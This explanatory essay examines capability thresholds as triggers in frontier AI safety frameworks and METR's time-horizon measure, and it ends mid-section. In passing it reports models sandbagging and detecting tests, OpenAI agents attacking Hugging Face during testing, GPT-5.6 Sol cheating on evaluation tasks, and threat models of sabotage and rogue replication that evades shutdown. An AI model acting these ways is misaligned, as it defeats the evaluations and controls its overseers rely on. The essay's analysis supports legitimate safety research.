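# Capability Thresholds as Triggers for AI Safety Measures, and Whether They Measure Risk

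## What capability triggers are and what it means for one to be valid

A capability threshold is a level of ability that an AI developer or lawmaker sets in advance. Once a model reaches it, stronger safeguards or some other stated response should follow. Many leading AI companies now publish threshold-based policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that list the abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. California and the European Union have since added thresholds to their own rules.

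In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI reported that its new model Astra had reached one of the company's own capability thresholds, the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Critical means, roughly, that with the right tools and access Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's policy, as reproduced in METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model at the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

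So a finding about Astra's capabilities changed what OpenAI had to do. That finding may not measure how dangerous Astra is, and most of the dispute over capability thresholds is about this gap between capability and danger.

### The if-then form

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the general form of these commitments. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or even development if Y is not ready. Karnofsky advocates this approach. He helped METR develop it in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt it. He is also fairly blunt about its limits, and his worked example shows clearly how the parts of a commitment fit together.

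In the example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person in making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky roughly defines this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise; the coaching gives them, for instance, a better than 10 percent chance of success. Y has two parts. The developer may release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run with the restrictions removed) well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer who can't do this should not deploy the model, or even store it.

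Capability triggers are attractive partly for political reasons, because people who strongly disagree about when such a model will exist, or whether it ever will, can still sign the same commitment. It requires safeguards next year if the model arrives then, as some expect, but only some testing if the model never arrives, as others expect.

The safeguards need a threshold too, because somebody has to judge whether they are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, describes this as the second of two judgements. Developers first ask whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they ask whether it is acceptable to deploy the model or train it further, given its safeguards and setting.

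### How the form spread

Early versions appeared in late 2023, when METR published a primer, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy (since revised), and OpenAI a beta of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which they would judge severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

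METR had three detailed policies to survey for the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It had twelve for the December 2025 edition, and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
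| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 |

The last row covers elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Without it, a low score means very little, yet only seven of the twelve companies say they intend to make that effort. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds by METR's count. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas most of the others describe an ability in words, and someone must then decide whether a model has it.

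In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) compare the same twelve companies and find that they have broadly similar worries (weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour) but plan quite different responses. At its top level, Meta commits to stopping development, while NVIDIA calls for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee. Bengio and colleagues consider the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that when nobody can compare or audit the thresholds, a company can defend whatever release speed it likes while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'.

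Lawmakers have mostly built on the company policies rather than replacing them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add other measures, such as risk estimates or a model's propensities.

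### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is any condition that sets off a stated response, and a model's capability is only one possible basis for it. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments let companies choose which basis to use.

*Training compute* is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers know a model's training compute early and can measure it easily. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large harmless ones, so it recommends compute as a first filter at best.

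*Risk thresholds* limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Other industries use them routinely. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators do not accept a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year. An AI risk threshold might prohibit a system from raising the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

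*Observed incidents* are the third kind, in which something goes wrong and the developer reacts. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then cut its research clusters off from the internet and extended monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the framework was also under revision. An incident is excellent evidence that such a thing can happen, but it comes after the fact, which might be tolerable for a break-in but would not be for a pandemic.

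That leaves *capability*, which a developer can test before releasing a model. Harm is what people care about, and Koessler and colleagues agree that setting thresholds on harm itself would be the principled choice. They still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. Karnofsky (2024) explains why in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Nuclear regulators quantify a limited set of accidents, those that damage a reactor core, and drug regulators look at trials. For a future model that helps somebody build a weapon, there are no past cases or statistics, and the evidence may arrive only once such models exist.

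His argument is slightly out of date, because cyber incidents involving AI now exist and people can study them. But a handful of incidents under unusual conditions is far too little data to calculate anything like a failure rate per flight hour, so the practical case for testing ability still holds.

The choice has a drawback. Koessler and colleagues want companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of how harm would occur to work out the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records a similar gap at OpenAI. The company calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.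 It does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to that definition. OpenAI scored 16 percent in that evaluation for setting a risk tolerance.

### From a test score to a harm

A capability threshold works as a safety measure only if we can correctly infer a real ability from a test score, what some actor can do with that ability, and what harm would result. Each inference can fail for different reasons.

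Karnofsky lays out a range of possible tests for his weapons example. The ideal would be an experiment in which ordinary people try to build and release the weapon, half of them with the model and half without, but this is too dangerous to run. A less direct test would have participants practise the hardest laboratory stages on a harmless stand-in. Alternatively, a human expert could play the part of a future model over a chat window, so that researchers learn which stages people get stuck on. The easiest test to run is a set of questions about biology. Most tests were of this kind when Karnofsky wrote, and they are mainly useful for ruling out a capability. Under this rule-out argument, a model that fails an easy quiz probably can't advise on the hard task, but passing the quiz doesn't show that a model can.

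Even the quiz score can misrepresent a model's ability, because the model may have seen the answers in training or the testers may not have tried very hard. Bengio and colleagues add that models in experiments sometimes underperform on purpose, which they call sandbagging, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Broader measures are also scores. The 50% time horizon, for example, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It takes several further inferences to get from that score to a prediction of injury.

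What people can and will do with a model's abilities depends partly on *access*, which is more restricted when the model sits behind a monitored service than when anyone can download its weights. It also depends on *intent*, meaning how many people want to do the thing and how hard they will try. *Safeguards* such as refusals and filters limit this use imperfectly. The most important measure is uplift, or how much more a person achieves with the model than with the best alternative. When the model itself is the actor, human intent is replaced by *propensity*, meaning what the model tends to do when left to act, which a test of ability alone doesn't measure.

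The last step depends on *defences*. Karnofsky notes that strict enough controls on DNA synthesis and other key materials might make it infeasible to build a biological weapon, even with expert advice. Software makers similarly hinder cyberattacks when they patch quickly.

Only the first of these steps is about the model in isolation. Anyone who sets a capability threshold has to make assumptions about access, intent and defences. These assumptions usually go unwritten, and they can become outdated while the threshold stays the same. Uplift, for example, depends on what the model is compared with. For its High level in biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with what is available now. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which successive models each add too little risk to cross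 a threshold while the total keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this but penalises a careful company whenever a careless one has already released something similar.

### Construct and predictive validity

Test designers distinguish two kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Predictive validity* is whether the score forecasts the outcome people care about, which for a safety trigger is harm. It therefore covers both the step from score to ability and the step from ability to harm.

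Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. They also report that good scores don't reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world. They cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

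InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, says that OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how capable systems may become, and want each company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass one. They favour basing these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is objective, but its construct validity as a measure of capability is uncertain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at finding security flaws while its perplexity hardly changed.

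A trigger can have one kind of validity without the other. A flawless test of knowledge about pathogens would have perfect construct validity, but it might not predict harm if nobody with that knowledge ever obtained the materials. Training compute is the reverse case. Computation is not dangerous in itself, but the amount used is somewhat informative because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models.

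Predictive validity is also much harder to check. The harms are rare, so there are few outcomes to compare with the scores. Acting on the trigger makes checking even harder. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and no harm follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous.

### False, missed and late alarms

A model can set off a trigger without being dangerous. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a biology exam reaches the threshold even though it can't help anyone in a laboratory. The developer then spends money on unneeded safeguards, and legitimate users lose access to something useful.

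A trigger can also fail to fire when a model is dangerous. Testers might spend an afternoon on a model and record a weak score, then a month later someone gives the same model better tools and it shows the capability they were testing for.

Lowering a threshold makes missed alarms less likely but false alarms more likely. In 2025 several developers announced either that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold or that a model had triggered an early-warning test, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Some of these may have been false alarms. Accepting them is sensible if a missed alarm could lead to thousands of deaths while a false one takes some engineering time and frustrates biologists, but the test itself cannot provide that judgement about harm.

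Triggers can also fail in a third way, by coming too late, which a more accurate test doesn't fix. Suppose a developer tests a model accurately against a well-chosen threshold, but only just before public release. If employees have already used the model for two months and a thief has copied the weights, any safeguards the test triggers come too late to cover that internal use or prevent the theft. OpenAI addresses this problem by requiring safeguards for Critical models during development. Even so, the attack on Hugging Face came in July and the first Critical designation in September. That order suggests the designation came too late, but it is also consistent with agents below the Critical threshold doing the damage because of how they behaved and how poorly OpenAI had contained them.

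To avoid responding too late, Karnofsky proposes a buffer: the response begins when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. This causes more false alarms. How wide the buffer should be depends on how much models improve between rounds of tests and how long the safeguards take to build.

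## How METR measures task length, and the limits of the measurement

The necessary size of a buffer depends on how fast models improve, and the most widely cited measure of that speed is the time horizon. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced it in March 2025. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

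Hours are a convenient unit. A benchmark scored by percentage correct stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, but a scale of hours can be extended as long as someone supplies longer tasks. The same scale can also cover models from both 2019 and 2026. Most people understand it immediately, which probably helps explain why some have proposed horizon levels as triggers for safety measures.

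### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Software checks every answer.

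METR then timed professionals, whom it calls "baseliners", on the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average but no prior knowledge of the particular task, and they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

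Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, through software that let it run commands and use tools. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the pass mark to match human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. The formula is:

p = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. Fitting the formula to the model's successes and failures gives β and h. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0), which is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

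METR's method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to put students and questions on a common scale. Exam designers infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it.

### A worked example

On the original suite, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and these two points are enough to determine the whole curve.

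The function σ equals 80 percent when its input is ln 4, or 1.386. The two horizons are log₂(289/27), or 3.42, doublings apart, so β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.405 per doubling. The odds of success therefore fall by a third each time the task length doubles.

A 16-hour (960-minute) task is log₂(960/289), or 1.73, doublings beyond the horizon. Multiplying by 0.405 gives 0.70, and 1 / (1 + e^0.70) is 0.33. The curve implies that a model with a horizon of less than five hours completes about a third of tasks that take a person two working days.

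Opus 4.5 would sometimes complete tasks much longer than its time horizon, and would still fail one in five tasks of about half an hour. If we extend the curve to shorter tasks, it reaches 95 percent reliability only at about two minutes, although Kwa and colleagues caution that their data can't support confident estimates at success rates that high.

The estimated success rate on the 16-hour task also depends on the kind of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which a model has a constant chance of failing per minute of human work. The success rate then halves with every 289 minutes, which gives one in ten for the 16-hour task instead of one in three. This curve fits Opus 4.5 poorly, because it would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. But the two curves agree at 50% and differ by a factor of three at 16 hours, which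 is reason for caution about any success rate that nobody has measured directly.

A model at its 50 percent time horizon mostly faces a mix of tasks it can nearly always do and tasks it can nearly never do, with few at close to even odds. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data to see how often one model's repeated attempts at one task all ended the same way. This should have happened for about 60 percent of the sets of attempts if the attempts were independent, but it happened for 83 percent. The difference matters for misuse because people can retry. Five independent attempts at even odds would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time, but retrying helps much less with a task that the model reliably fails.

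### The series and its doubling times

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-2 added at one end and Claude Mythos Preview at the other, the series up to May 2026 looks like this:

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
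| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 (METR's test: March) | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that last eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 changed little, to 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

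These figures are compatible because they cover different periods of a trend that has sped up. The long-run figure includes the slow years of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The period since 2024 mostly contains models from when developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, forecast that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

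Estimates from the shortest time windows are also the least certain because they include few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025 and put little confidence in the trend from those years alone.

The choice of window makes a large difference to forecasts. Horizons grow about 3.4-fold in a year if they double every 207 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which would take more than two years on the slow trend and about eleven months on the fast one.

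The newest estimate falls in between. METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth per year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* had calculated from the January data, so the expected slowdown had not appeared by November. As a rough check, growth from 12 hours in February to about 40 hours in September gives a similar doubling time of about four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

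### Whose hours they are

The whole scale depends on measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks, and critics have strongly criticized these measurements. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers.

The measurement has biases in both directions. METR's baseliners succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR averages the times of only the successful attempts. The people who failed might well have needed longer, so this probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

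Unfamiliarity with the code has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and the code's maintainers took on a small set of coding jobs from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. So a horizon of five hours based on contractors' times may be somewhere between 17 minutes and an hour for someone who knows the code. Hourly pay could also lengthen the times, since it gives contractors less reason to hurry than a bonus for speed would.

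METR doesn't really dispute this. Kwa and colleagues say that a time horizon is always relative to a field, a set of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the people timed. They argue that the trend is more reliable than any single value. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time doesn't change. Even a tenfold error shifts the date at which models reach a given level by only 3.3 doubling times.

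That argument supports the trend well, but it gives much weaker support to a trigger set at a particular number of hours. A tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the long-run rate and a year at the November rate, so the error would set off the trigger that much too early or too late.

The defence also assumes that the error is the same for short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that it wasn't for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems whose times annotators had estimated. Their method gave a doubling time of about 70 days on these problems, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year. The annotators had underestimated the times for the easiest problems by the most, which made weaker models look worse than they were and so steepened the trend.

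METR's own suite has come to rely more on estimates. Researchers estimated the length of about 12 percent of tasks in the original paper. In the enlarged suite, Nguyen and Fithian report, 29 percent of tasks use an expert's estimate instead of measured times. Measuring a long task is expensive because it means paying several engineers to spend two or three days each on it, and some of them will fail. But few of the long tasks have measured human times, and the newest models' results depend on those tasks.

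### Whether the curve fits

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the whole project rests on the flawed premise that human time measures difficulty. The premise certainly has exceptions, since models fail at some simple spatial problems that people solve in moments and can quickly finish some work that takes people a very long time.

For METR's own tasks, though, the premise holds up quite well. Human time accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in models' average success rates, and Nguyen and Fithian also find it strongly predictive across the suite as a whole. But they cite two analyses outside software in which human time and AI success were only weakly related. One was METR's own attempt to repeat the analysis on video understanding, and the other was a study by Mertens and colleagues (2026) of a broad range of economically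 relevant tasks. Marcus's objection therefore has little force against the chart as a measure of software skill, but much more against quoting it as a measure of AI ability in general.

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that it is close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for models.

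Some doublings are therefore harder to achieve than others. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. Most of the flat stretch lies between GPT-4's 4 minutes and o1's 40, so the gap between them probably exaggerates how much models improved between early 2023 and late 2024.

To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian hid some groups of tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. They compared the curves with a version of METR's formula that gives all models the same slope and mostly predicts better than the original. The new curves predicted better than this version on all twelve measures used. For some models with horizons of a few minutes, the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's published 95 percent intervals.

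Even so, they don't challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' underlying ability without converting it into hours, the chart was almost identical to METR's. METR seems to have measured something real and steadily growing, but converted it into human time a little inaccurately.

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and corrected a fault in its own analysis, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. When horizons double every four months, a 20 percent reduction is equivalent to less than six weeks of progress. Errors of this kind are small compared with the uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and smaller still compared with the measurement problems with the longest tasks in the suite.

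### Where the suite runs out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. As Lee explains, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. The confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range equal to more than a year of progress at recent rates. David Rein of METR urged readers to take the organisation's warnings about noise literally.

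According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, so a single result changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, a drop in success rate from 50 percent to 30 percent corresponds to a fourfold increase in task length. The fit also uses the shorter tasks, which steadies it somewhat, but they provide little information about exactly where a very capable model begins to fail.

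METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task suite as nearly saturated: the best models solve almost everything in it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

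This also undermines the argument that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. METR measures every model on the same tasks, so if those tasks are unusually easy, all the horizons rise together and the slope doesn't change. But only the newest models can do tasks long enough for the few very long ones to affect their horizons much. If those very long tasks happen to be easy, the newest horizons rise, the older ones don't, and progress appears to accelerate. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

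When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated in some attempts, a problem that longer tasks wouldn't solve. Its estimated horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it is an extrapolation.

None of the obvious ways to score a run in which the model cheated is clearly right. If METR counts the run as a failure, it underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. If it counts the run as a success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. METR could discard the run, but then the remaining tasks are those where cheating was harder or otherwise less likely, and these may not be typical.

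The resulting spread is about 25-fold, nearly twice the range of the statistical interval for Opus 4.6. If a developer had set a threshold at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it under two of METR's three scorings and stayed well below it under the other. The cheating is relevant to safety however METR scores it, because it is evidence about the model's propensity, which the time horizon does not record.

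### Tidy tasks and the November 2026 update

The most common complaint about the chart is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing or whether somebody has done it well. Witkin emphasizes the differences that METR itself lists. Hardly any of the tasks involve other agents or a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes.

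Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

This partly answers the complaint, but even the messiest tasks in the suite had automatic scoring, as did all the others. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, so models could be improving fastest on the kind of task that METR could include.

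METR's November update addresses this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, which its full title also describes as "getting harder to measure". METR added some more open-ended tasks and some with much longer estimated human times than the original suite had, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

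The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, and the task-length estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from those tasks. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models also performed worse than humans at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said the result didn't surprise him.

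The update therefore repairs part of the old suite and gives the tidiness complaint more support than METR's earlier data did, but the difficulty with human times remains. A working week is longer than any task in the previous suite, and the times for the longest new tasks are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that the roughly straight relation between time and difficulty is not guaranteed to continue beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, so that a small gain in ability would add many hours to a model's horizon, or it could just as easily steepen, so that the same gain would add few.

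If experts have to score every answer to a judgement task, METR can run far fewer attempts than if a program scored them, and the experts may disagree. It is also hard to assign a length in hours to a task such as rating an argument, because more time doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer.

Another test of the chart is to compare it with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data prove METR's chart is badly misleading. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October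 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's percentages into rough horizons. Placing each band of tasks at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Naam is plainly right about the level, since a working week is nearly twenty times longer than two hours and OpenAI had already released Astra by October. The case on growth is less clear, because the two horizons give a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than its original seven.

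This calculation is fragile because it uses only four percentages, and OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates itself. Still, the result resembles the 2025 finding by Kwa and colleagues that performance on messier tasks was lower but improved about as fast. But Naam's 80 percent figures suggest that reliability may be improving more slowly than the ability to succeed half the time.

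Success rates for OpenAI's agents varied widely by type of work, which is another reason not to rely on one number. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

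## Using task length to rule risk in or out

A time horizon can serve as a safety trigger once somebody has named a horizon at which a model could do serious harm. While models stay far below that level, the measurement supports a rule-out argument based on long software tasks instead of the biology quiz. METR made this argument about OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and about a successor that November. By June 2026, METR could no longer rely on the horizon for this argument.

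### GPT-5 and the levels of concern

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 and judged that all the dangers it considered were unlikely. OpenAI lists these dangers in the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). They were that GPT-5 might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead them about its abilities, sabotage their work, or achieve "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and avoids shutdown.

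METR's main evidence was GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. (METR later estimated about three hours using a larger set of tasks.) OpenAI's previous model, o3, had a time horizon of an hour and a half, so GPT-5 was on trend. METR also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that it failed because it lacked the ability, not because the tasks were faulty. An argument that rules out risk needs tasks like these, because without them nobody can tell where the model's ability ends.

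*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of the measure, reports the horizons that METR suggested would be worrying. A model may need a horizon of tens of hours to substantially automate AI research, and of one month to catastrophically harm society. Both figures are rough judgements. If we take 20 hours as the low end of "tens of hours", GPT-5's horizon would have had to grow about ninefold to reach the first level and 74-fold to reach the second, a working month of 167 hours.

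The gap had to be large enough to allow for further development beyond GPT-5 because, as METR acknowledged, a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use or theft. METR therefore claimed that its conclusions should hold even after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. In its next assessment, METR conceded that this was somewhat circular, since it had defined the further development it judged safe as development that would add only limited capability.

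### A ceiling for the next six months

That next assessment, in November 2025, covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. This time METR asked how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months. It resampled its data many times, each time calculating a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a current horizon to start from. It began each projection 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had equally capable models in-house before the release. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

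The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other reasonable methods would stay below 20 hours, so it took 20 hours as its ceiling and argued that even this was too low for tenfold acceleration or rogue replication. (It left out sabotage inside the company, because it had found it hard to decide what should count.)

The argument about acceleration is that a model with a 20-hour horizon would need too much human checking to speed up research tenfold. It would still fail half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be only about five hours, so it would also fail more than one in five day-long tasks. A tenfold speed-up leaves researchers a tenth of the original time for everything they still do themselves. METR thinks that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail takes more than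 a tenth of the time needed to write it, so checking alone would use up all the time they had left. Rogue replication looked harder still, because the model would have to operate reliably while police and fraud investigators were trying to find it.

METR also assumed that agents do worse in real settings than on its tasks. Models that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In a randomised trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools. The tidiness that critics dislike in METR's tasks therefore helps here, because a low horizon is more reassuring if tidy tasks overstate what a model can do.

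But the ceiling left little margin, even though METR had called its projection aggressive. In March 2026, before the six months were over, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, above the 13-hour figure. This doesn't count as a failed forecast, because METR had made the projection for OpenAI's models.

### What the argument assumes

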